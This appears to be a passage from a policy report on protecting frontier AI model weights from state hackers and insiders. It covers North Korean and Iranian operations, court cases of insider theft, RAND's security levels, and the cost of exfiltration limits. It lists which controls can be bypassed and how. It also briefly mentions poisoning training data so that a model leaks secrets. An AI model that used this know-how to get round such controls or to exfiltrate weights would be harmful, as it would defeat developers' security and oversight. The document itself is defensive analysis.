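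OpenAI's system for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the bad versions. That system had access to the certificate that shows customers an app really comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the hackers probably didn't get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no sign that they had reached customer data or intellectual property. One of the mistakes in the system's setup was that it had no waiting period before using newly published packages, and OpenAI sped up the introduction of one. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the company still had to replace signing certificates again after a later attack of the same kind.

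In June, the same North Korean hackers attacked users of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. They took over the account of someone who could publish it and added a malicious imitation of a popular date library to more than 140 packages. They had published a harmless version of the imitation the day before, presumably to make it look legitimate. Microsoft (2026), which calls the group Sapphire Sleet, found that the malware searched each computer for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and listed the programs installed on it. The hackers then chose valuable victims and gave themselves lasting control of those victims' computers.

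The targets in November were again cryptocurrency firms. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group exploited AI coding assistants to get malware into firms in North America and Europe. None of these operations is known to have targeted model weights, but they show that North Korea can get malware onto the machines of people who build AI.

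### Iran's hackers

Iran's two main sponsors of hacking are the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence. Security companies give the hacking groups nicknames.

| Group | Who runs it | Usual way in | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming Kitten | Revolutionary Guards | Posing as a journalist or academic to steal passwords | Spying on dissidents, officials and researchers |
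| CyberAv3ngers | Revolutionary Guards | Default passwords on industrial equipment | Breaking into American water utilities in 2023 |
| MuddyWater | Ministry of Intelligence | Phishing emails and known flaws | Spying on governments and telephone companies |
| Pioneer Kitten | Contractors working for the state | Known flaws in remote-access equipment | Selling access to ransomware gangs |

Iranian hackers mostly use simple methods. In October 2024, the FBI and allied agencies described them trying common passwords on many accounts, then sending users login requests until one approved. In June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran, American agencies warned that Iran's hackers might retaliate against companies with outdated software or weak passwords, although the agencies had seen no coordinated campaign. By April 2026, the FBI and five other agencies were reporting that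 Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting industrial controllers across American critical infrastructure.

Simple methods can work very well for a patient attacker. Iranian hackers spent about 14 months inside Albanian government systems before wiping them in 2022. They got in through a SharePoint flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2019. Between 2013 and 2017, Iranians working partly for the Revolutionary Guards stole more than 31 terabytes of research from several hundred universities, largely by tricking professors into giving up their passwords. The stolen research was about 20 times the size of Kimi K3's weights, though it came from many poorly guarded places.

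Iranian groups are better known for using AI companies' products than for breaking into their systems. Google reported in January 2025 that they were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes Iranian influence operations, but none of its six hacking cases is Iranian. Anthropic chose notable cases, so this is only weak evidence that Iran isn't interested. In June 2025, the security company Check Point caught the Iranian group Charming Kitten impersonating security professionals to get passwords from Israeli computer scientists, which is the nearest thing to a campaign against AI researchers.

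### Where they belong on RAND's scale

Every technique in the Bybit theft was within reach of a crime syndicate. No public account mentions a zero-day. For OC3, the category that covers crime syndicates, RAND scores social engineering at 5 and attacks through a supplier's services at 4, so it would expect a syndicate to succeed at either more often than not.

I would still put North Korea's targeted operations in OC4. Its hackers work from places where no Western police force can arrest them, and they can draw on a large overseas workforce and launder over a billion dollars. They also have zero-days when they need them. Microsoft caught a North Korean group using one against the Chromium browser in August 2024. The Axios and Mastra attacks look more like OC3, because they hit whoever happened to install the software. OC5 seems too high, since no public evidence suggests that North Korea's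 expertise is years ahead of everyone else's.

Iran ranks below North Korea. It often guesses passwords and exploits old flaws, which are OC2 methods, and its better impersonation campaigns are OC3. Its operation against Albania had OC4 patience and state protection, but the hackers got in with an OC2 method. Iran could probably mount an OC4 operation against an AI developer if it cared enough, but it would need its best people.

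Both placements are uncertain. RAND's experts gave widely varying answers about supply-chain attacks and human spying, which are what North Korea does best.

### When the same hackers are in scope and when they are not

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers attacks by a state's hackers unless the hackers have singled the company out. The Axios attack would have been in scope if it had hit Anthropic instead of OpenAI, but a fake stock-trading program that the same group sent to one of Anthropic's engineers would have been out of scope, even with identical malware.

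The Mastra attack shows how hard this distinction is to apply. The hackers first infected anyone they could, then concentrated on the most valuable machines. An attack like that would be in scope when it reached Anthropic, but would arguably go out of scope once a hacker noticed whose computer it was. The same problem arises if a fake worker applies to 200 companies and Anthropic happens to hire him.

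The exclusion means only that Anthropic's standard doesn't commit it to stopping a North Korean team that keeps trying after its first attempt fails, so Anthropic may still need defences against North Korea.

### What they would do with the weights

North Korea could obviously use a stolen model to steal more money through hacking. A stolen closed model has a clear advantage over a free one at hacking, as the British and American test in July showed. North Korea could also sell the weights, as it has sold missiles. Iran would probably use a model more for surveillance, propaganda and weapons work.

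North Korea is learning to run AI models itself. The South Korean security firm Genians found evidence that Kimsuky, a North Korean spying group, had set up tools for running models on its own machines, according to Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026). AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) adds that the group had collected software that could help it automate attacks and sort through stolen documents. Hobbyists use the kind of tools Genians found to run small models, but a frontier model needs far more hardware.

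Sanctions and export controls bar both countries from buying advanced chips openly. This makes it very hard to build a large data centre, but running one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes only a machine or two. North Korea can hide thousands of workers behind false names, so it could presumably rent those machines or smuggle them in. Renting 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a month would cost about 0.03 percent of what it took from Bybit, but the rental company might notice and cut it off. Iran has a larger economy and more engineers, but it would also find it very hard to build a data centre that could run thousands of copies.

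Either country might try to make up for its weaknesses by getting help from Russia or China. Russia has reason to help North Korea, which has sent it troops and shells for the war in Ukraine. But lending a zero-day is risky, because if the borrower is caught using it, the software's maker will fix the flaw and the lender will lose it too. I expect an ally to share training or older tools more readily than its best tools.

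These states can also buy hacking tools from brokers. In 2025, a former executive at an American defence contractor admitted selling a Russian broker tools meant only for the US government and its allies. The US Treasury then announced sanctions in February 2026 (*Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*). Tools built by top-tier states also sometimes leak. In 2017, North Korea built its WannaCry ransomware around a hacking tool that someone had taken from America's National Security Agency and published. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the victims were those who hadn't installed it.

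### What SL3 would probably have stopped

The judgements below assume that each operation had been an attempt to reach weights at a developer with a complete SL3 defence.

| Operation | RAND grade | In Anthropic's scope? | Would SL3 protect the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian password guessing and known flaws | OC2 | If indiscriminate | Almost certainly; SL2 might be enough |
| Charming Kitten impersonating a colleague | OC3 | Not if aimed at Anthropic | Probably |
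| Poisoned software, as with Axios and Mastra | OC3 | Yes, at first | Probably |
| Fake worker in a job without access to weights | OC3 to OC4 | If he applied everywhere | Probably, though he might still be hired |
| Fake worker on a team that handles weights | OC4 | No | Doubtful |
| Bybit-style attack through a chosen supplier | OC4 | No | Doubtful |

The Axios attack is the best evidence for the "probably" answers. It got malware running inside OpenAI, which may not have reached SL3, and apparently went no further. But the hackers weren't looking for weights, so the attack is a weak test of whether they could have stolen them.

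Bybit is the hardest case to judge. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security and for suppliers as secure as the developer itself. One altered website defeated all of Bybit's signatures, so they amounted to a single layer. A developer that met both requirements might have caught the hackers, although a team that had studied its defences would have looked for another way in.

North Korea could also try again after a failed attempt, because police can't reach a unit in Pyongyang as they can a criminal gang. A developer at SL3 can therefore expect to keep out Iran's usual operations and North Korea's indiscriminate ones, but it would need something closer to SL4 if North Korea put as much effort into stealing the developer's weights as it did into stealing Bybit's money.

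## Insiders and departing employees

A developer's own staff, unlike a North Korean agent who must first get hired, already have passwords, badges and their colleagues' trust. They can therefore skip most of the steps an outside hacker has to get through. In the main court cases so far, insiders at AI companies took documents and code, and the public records contain no claim that anyone took weights.

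### Why insiders steal

An opportunistic insider uses the access his job gives him, with little planning or outside help. A sophisticated insider has unusual skill or a powerful backer.

| Insider | Example | Opportunistic or sophisticated? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves for a rival | Xuechen Li at xAI, according to xAI | Usually opportunistic |
| Takes secrets to a foreign company | Linwei Ding at Google; the defence-contractor executive who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker | Either, depending on his seniority and how much the buyer helps |
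| Acts on belief | Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba | Opportunistic if alone, sophisticated if a spy agency directs him |
| Acts under threat | An employee whom a spy agency blackmails | Usually sophisticated, because the agency picks the target and the method |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, describes one way spies coerce people. A spy persuades someone to do a minor favour, then tells him it was a crime and threatens to report him unless he does more. The report also lists seduction, for which a small field with frequent conferences offers many opportunities.

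The cases below are all of the first two kinds, perhaps because greedy or ambitious employees are more common than spies, or because spies are better at not getting caught.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he started copying internal files on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. This got the contents past the software Google used to catch data leaving its network.

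About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent the next winter in China helping it raise money, and by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company there. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that he uploaded more documents whenever investors asked for more technical detail.

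Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, about 18 months after the first upload. It had learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in China (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Prosecutors said he had asked a former intern to scan his badge at a Google office to make it seem he was at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

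The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he saw too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The United States has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess reported in October (*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

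The judge described the ex-Google engineer's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for a year and a half, which shows that a large technology company can fail to catch even an unsophisticated insider.

Simple controls would have made Ding's task much harder, though a determined employee could still have photographed his screen. Google could have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts, the route he used. It could also have given him access to fewer documents. Ding's lawyers, arguing that Google had not really kept the documents secret, said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and that nobody seemed to understand the company's system of confidentiality labels. They also said that Ding had never used the documents, passed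 them on or tried to sell them.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its model, Grok. The following account comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025) and gives only xAI's side, although xAI says Li admitted the main facts in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present.

On 25 July 2025, Li received the last of about $7 million for his xAI shares. On the same day, he copied confidential files, which he had renamed and compressed, from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

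xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. It demanded the files back that day, and Li changed the password to the account that held them. He later said that he couldn't remember the new one.

The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but it doesn't allege that Li took any. It describes the stolen material only as "cutting-edge AI technologies", and the files came from a laptop, which is unlikely to have held a full copy of a frontier model.

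xAI's software recorded the transfer without stopping it. If it had blocked large uploads to unknown accounts until somebody approved them, Li would have needed another way out. Checking the logs before his last day would also have helped, because xAI could have confronted him while he was still an employee, but by then he already had the copy.

xAI's review, though it took 17 days, might have been fast enough to protect weights. In Brundage's example, a daily limit on outgoing data means that copying a model takes 20 days, so a review as slow as xAI's would have come three days before the thief finished. This assumes the thief couldn't raise the limit, but someone in Li's position, with responsibilities across all of xAI's technology, might have been able to.

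xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging employees to bring secrets with them. The judge dismissed the case in February 2026, finding that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. She dismissed it for good in June. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she ruled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The suit against Li himself and an FBI investigation were still under way that month, as heise online's *AI secrets* notes.

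### Cases outside AI companies

Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company near Los Angeles, copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices. The files included designs for technology that detects nuclear missile launches. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 and got 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice, nearly four times Ding's sentence. Blocking laptops from writing to external drives would have stopped this method.

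In June 2026 an Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Limiting who can open such designs, the obvious control, does not stop theft by an engineer who needs them for his job. The case did not involve model weights.

Prison sentences range from time served to almost four years, which may do little to deter someone who expects to make millions from a theft. An insider who plans to move abroad has even less to fear. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on making theft difficult.

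### Why know-how leaves more easily than weights

Ana Montes memorised documents at her job at the Defense Intelligence Agency and typed them up in the evening, rather than taking them home. An employee can steal a training technique in the same way, but not a model's weights, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how thieves might get what they call algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND had used for weights. Six are new:

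- learning secrets from former employees;
- drawing them out of current ones in friendly conversation;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

Most of these vectors work because an insight can be very short. The experts thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. They rated some vectors, including former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

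RAND's SL2 requires a developer to keep weights on servers and off laptops. That isn't practical for research insights, because researchers need them for their work, and the same idea may be in code, in a chat message, on a whiteboard and in several people's heads. Even an internal coding assistant can leak insights if it has read the whole codebase and repeats parts of it to someone without access to those parts.

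The report therefore defines five separate levels of protection for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to a grade of attacker. A developer also needs suitable security for its weights, partly because weights reveal some of the insights behind them.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | Very little beyond the basic security that weights need |
| ISL2 | OC2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
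| ISL3 | OC3 | No personal devices or removable drives; limits on copying text and taking screenshots; software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Searches on leaving secure areas; compulsory holidays, so that someone else can notice irregularities; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | OC5 | Security clearance or its equivalent; no remote work on protected insights; housing on site |

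ISL3 includes measures against all three methods that Ding, Li and Gong used. It also divides research into formal compartments, and ISL4 adds encryption between them, so that a planted employee can reach only one of them.

It is therefore more plausible than the court cases suggest that developers can keep insiders away from weights. Ding and Li took material they had on their laptops for work. Most employees never need a copy of the weights, so a developer can refuse them one without slowing their work much. But the cases are little evidence of how well this would work, because neither man is known to have tried to take weights.

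The size of the file also gives only limited protection. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fit on a pocket-sized drive and take 26 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. Size helps against somebody uploading from home, but to stop technicians in the data centre, the developer has to make sure that they can't plug anything in or that whatever they copy is encrypted.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also help different people. A thief can use stolen weights straight away, but an insight is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to build on it. A terrorist group would have had little use for Ding's 2,000 pages, but a Chinese AI company might have found them very useful. Leaks of insights, which are the hardest to prevent, therefore mostly help states and large companies, and partial security is already not expected to stop the strongest states.

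There are two exceptions. Some insights, such as better ways of retraining or prompting a finished model, take few resources to apply, so a small group could use them to get better results from a free model. A thief can also sell an insight he can't use himself to someone who can.

### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover the threat from "sophisticated" insiders, whom its policy defines by their access to systems that process the weights. An engineer with Li's responsibilities would almost certainly have met that definition, even though Li covered his tracks clumsily.

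The definition mattered in the LessWrong argument between Habryka and Karnofsky over whether Anthropic was keeping its security promises. Karnofsky had suggested that staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models could count as insiders. Habryka estimated that the exclusion would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. He said that he and the people he had asked, many of whom knew something about security, had expected 50 to 100, all at Anthropic.

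The difference matters because the risk rises with the number of people who could steal the weights. Suppose each has a one-in-10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is then about 0.7 percent with 75 people and 22 percent with 2,500. Anthropic justified excluding more insiders in May 2025 by saying that relatively few employees could steal the weights, a reason that is much weaker if the larger number is right.

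Karnofsky replied that the number was too high. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and he didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. Most of those who met the definition would be Anthropic's own staff. He also said he didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead.

His answer shrinks the group that Anthropic excludes, but it also means Anthropic has promised to stop everyone else. The standard must now protect against, for example, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights. Habryka thought many such people could probably steal the weights if their bosses helped them avoid supervision, which on this reading would mean Anthropic was breaking its policy. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against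 them, though he said he wasn't up to date on how it had checked its partners' controls. He added that Anthropic could exclude a group from the standard and still be concerned about a theft by someone in that group.

Another participant argued that Habryka was confusing being near a machine with being able to read what is on it. Amazon designed Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, so that no employee, however senior, can access customers' data. Nitro has no master account, even for maintenance. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

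Habryka was not persuaded. He said that attackers with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of breaking into it, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need before they could withstand such attacks. He thought a moderately skilled team with free access to a typical rack could read the weights while the machines were using them.

The two arguments partly concern different thieves. A system like Nitro should stop a bored or bitter technician from logging in to a server, and if he opened one up instead, he would have to do it without his colleagues noticing. An executive who wanted a rival's model could assign a team to the job and tell the guards to let them work. The argument in favour of cloud hardware is therefore most convincing when the thief is an opportunistic insider. It also depends on Google's and Microsoft's systems being as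 good as Amazon's, and the participant assumed that any competent provider's would be.

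## Security controls that stop weaker attackers, and their cost

Besides using secure cloud hardware, a developer can protect the weights by controlling who can log in, what software those users' computers run and how fast data can leave. Most of these controls are ordinary good practice, and together they can stop many criminals and insiders at a moderate price. Stopping states takes restrictions that are much harder to work under.

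### Anthropic's ten controls

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic named ten notable controls from the larger set that protects the weights of its most capable models. By May 2025 the company had added more than 100 controls to reach its ASL-3 standard, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic doesn't say which grade of attacker each control should stop, so the grades below are rough judgements. They could change if AI tools make criminal gangs more skilled.

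| Control | What it makes harder | Whom it should mostly stop | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes over the network before anyone notices | OC2 and much of OC3 | Patient copying; a drive that someone carries out |
| Two-person approval | Reaching the weights through one hacked or bribed employee | OC2, and lone insiders in OC3 | Two people working together; a deceived approver |
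| Approved software only | Running malware on staff computers | OC1, OC2 and much of OC3 | Flaws in approved programs |
| Hardware login keys | Using fake login pages to steal access | OC1 to OC3 | Hijacking a session after the login |
| Authorised devices | Logging in from the thief's own computer | OC1, OC2 and much of OC3 | Working through an employee's laptop |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Copying weights to an outside account | OC2, and opportunistic insiders in OC3 | Someone who can change the restrictions |
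| Short privileged sessions | Using a stolen session for long | OC2; slows OC3 | A thief who finishes within the hour or steals the next session |
| Separated networks | Moving from a minor system to one that holds weights | OC2 and much of OC3 | A badly configured link; staff with access to both |
| Central monitoring | Going unnoticed | OC2 and much of OC3, if someone responds in time | Activity that looks like normal work |
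| Approved network locations | Using stolen credentials from elsewhere | OC1 to OC3, if outsiders | Working from inside an approved network |

The controls are more useful in combination. Suppose a criminal gang goes after an engineer who works with the weights:

1. The gang sends him to a fake login page. His hardware key works only with the real site, so the gang gets nothing it can use.
2. It sends him a malicious program, but his laptop runs only approved software.
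3. It finds a flaw in an approved program and steals the token that keeps him logged in. The token is useless outside approved networks, so the gang has to work through his laptop, and he must log in again every hour.
4. It asks for access to the weights in his name. He would normally have to use a physical key and give a reason, and a second employee must agree. The permission also expires.
5. If the gang gets that far, it can't save the weights to its own cloud storage, and sending them out over the network is slow and may set off an alarm.

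The hackers who robbed Bybit started with a malicious program and stolen session tokens, so the second and third steps might have stopped or at least slowed them. A state team with several zero-days could get past more of the steps and could also try to recruit the second employee.

In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to these controls and ways of bypassing them.

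### Why layers stop weak attackers better than strong ones

RAND calls a layer of security independent only if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. It asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

As an invented example, suppose a criminal gang has a 30 percent chance of beating each layer of security and a top state's hackers have an 80 percent chance. The gang would get through two layers 9 percent of the time and four layers 0.8 percent of the time. The state's hackers would get through two layers 64 percent of the time, four layers 41 percent of the time and eight layers 17 percent of the time. Two layers can therefore keep out most criminal gangs while still letting the best state hackers through more often than not.

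Anthropic's ten controls aren't ten layers in this sense. Someone who took over the login system, for example, might be able to weaken the hardware keys, device checks and session limits all at once.

### Keeping the file from people who are allowed to use it

Two-person approval decides who may reach the weights. RAND's SL3 goes further, because even authorised staff should be unable to copy the file freely. RAND suggests three ways to let them work with it:

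- Staff use only a few functions that the security team has checked, such as sending the model text and getting text back.
- Staff run any code they like on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can leave it.
- Staff have full access in a room with no outside connection, and guards make sure that nobody takes storage devices in or out.

RAND would let at most 100 people use the second method, 50 use the third, and 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

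This is probably where SL3 hinders researchers most. RAND notes that many current practices break SL3's rule, including using popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, because that software gives full access to the weights. A developer would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into the isolated room.

SL3 also calls for background checks on all staff, with extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. Colleagues can also help spot insider threats. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

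### How much a data limit slows a thief

A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a copy with only four bits per weight can still perform well, and that even part of some models might be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

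| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 5% of the file per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for one SL3 server) | About 570 years | About 57 years |

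Compression research published in 2026 shortens such times.

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. Suppose the developer's monitoring has a 5 percent chance of detecting the copying on any given day. It then has about a 9 percent chance of detecting a 44-hour theft and is almost certain to detect one that takes 185 days. If the thief needs only a tenth of the file, the 185 days become 18.5 and the chance of detection falls to about 61 percent.

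The limit also has to apply to all accounts combined. RAND suggests allowing up to 50 researcher accounts to take out one gigabyte a month each. A single researcher would need more than 160 years to remove two terabytes, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, three times the useful tenth of the file. Elsewhere, RAND suggests a far lower total for such a server, 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

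RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate research. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and experimental. They had already helped, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could restrict the flow. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to steal the weights before someone noticed.

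A technician with a plug-in drive could bypass any network limit. This is one reason SL3 also requires routine searches of data centres for unauthorised devices and forbids the developer from storing its weights on machines it shares with other companies.

### Why SL4 is such a large step

At SL3, a developer can still rely on ordinary computers running carefully chosen software. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for the critical protections, because state hackers may have many zero-days. The developer has to build those protections into specialised hardware.

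| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | On some ways of using the weights | On every connection, in hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, with several people approving each removal |
| Phones and laptops | Routine searches for unauthorised devices | None near the machines | Frequent inspection of every device in the isolated network |
| Outside software | Well-established code, and as little as possible | Only programs that pass a strict review | Only the developer's own or from an extremely reliable source |
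| Physical access | Guards or locks at all times | Needs more than two people's say-so | Armed guards; nobody works alone |

(SL5's 50 gigabytes a month is more than SL4's example would allow for a two-terabyte model. But people review everything that leaves at SL5, whereas SL4's allowance is for connections that run continuously.)

The SL4 data limit could interfere with selling a model. Five percent of two terabytes per year is about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 700 tokens a second. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, one protected copy could serve about 15 customers at once. The developer could run many copies, each with its own allowance, but a thief could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND says that setting the limit more accurately will take further research.

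SL4 would also disrupt how developers build models. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail SL4's security review because they depend on so much outside code. It also suspects that standard cloud services couldn't isolate the weights well enough. The security team could veto commercial decisions, and changes to the code that handles weights would have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people could object.

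At SL5, RAND would keep the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, which worked with security staff from AI companies, sets out 43 controls and concentrates on those that take years to prepare. The draft calls for keeping the weights in "enclaves", isolated areas each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Staff would have to carry any transfer above that limit out on encrypted media.

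This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange huge amounts of data during training. The draft mentions carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative option. It also calls for chips that protect the weights even if someone physically attacks the chips. Commercial chips don't yet offer this, and chip makers need years to add such features.

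The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would make more of its money from using the model internally, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet. SL5 is therefore easier to imagine for a secret research model than for one with millions of customers.

### What the controls cost

RAND's benchmarks list measures and staff numbers, but not prices or timetables.

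| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Two dozen, or 5% of all employees if that is more | About 100 or more | No number given |
| Time to reach it | No public estimate by level | No public estimate by level | Perhaps five years of research and development |
| Money | No public figure | No public figure | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites, by Nevo's estimate |
| Effect on research | Waiting for approvals; some tools need replacing | Significantly larger losses of productivity and convenience | Training across several sites may be impossible |

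RAND judges that developers could take the most urgent measures within about a year if they prioritised them, which is the closest it comes to a timetable. The five-year figure for SL5 comes from a forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The SL5 Task Force hopes to move faster, with companies ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to take 5 to 10 percent of its employees. In May 2025 the figure, including people in "security-adjacent" jobs, was 5.2 percent, just inside that range.

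For a company of 2,000 people, 5 percent is 100 employees. If each costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is $50 million a year, much less than the hundreds of millions it takes to develop one leading model.

At a company that size, SL3 requires about as many security staff as SL4. SL4 is much harder to reach because it places restrictions on everyone else and needs security staff with rarer skills. SL3 requires one person with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, while SL4 requires at least ten, as well as experts who can find important zero-days themselves.

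Slower research may be the biggest drawback of these controls, and no developer seems to have published a figure for it. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped with the routine reviews. That claim covers only one control, and Anthropic had an interest in making it. Staff also lose time waiting for a colleague's approval, logging in again every hour and asking for permission to install a program. Each delay is short, but a researcher may face several in a day.

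RAND's experts largely agreed on which controls SL1 to SL3 need, and argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity. Reviewers doubt that even Anthropic and OpenAI have fully reached SL3, so SL3 may be more expensive than it appears.

### Making every developer meet the standard

Other industries have kept careless companies from undercutting careful ones by holding every company to the same security standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American schemes of this kind, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid and payment cards.

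They found that a scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance, and penalties or rewards. Several schemes fell short on at least one of these:

- The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005.
- The office that protects health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.
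- Some of the scanning tools for the payment-card scheme missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites.

A certificate can therefore be misleading, and an AI scheme would need inspectors who try to break in as well as people who check paperwork. It would also need a standard to check against, and NIST, the American standards agency, is still developing controls for AI systems that will cover model weights.

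The payment-card scheme is the closest precedent for partial security, because the industry set it up to stop widespread fraud, not attacks by foreign militaries. But Mitch and colleagues expect that an industry-run certificate for AI would give developers little incentive to join and might set weaker standards. The careless developers that thieves would target are the most likely to stay out. A law would cover all developers and could demand more, but it would impose a heavier burden, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Mitch and colleagues can't say which type of scheme protects best, because too few companies publish data on their security.

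### Does better security encourage a race?

One objection to securing weights is that it makes winning an AI race more valuable. If rivals can't steal each new model, the winner keeps its lead, so developers may race harder and take less care.

This argument against partial security is weak when the main rival is a top-tier state. Suppose a lead over China is worth 100 points to the United States if China can't steal the weights, and nothing if it can. If China has a 90 percent chance of stealing them, the lead is worth 10 points on average. SL3 isn't designed to change that chance, so it leaves the incentive to race roughly unchanged. If SL5 cut the chance to 20 percent, the lead would be worth 80 points.

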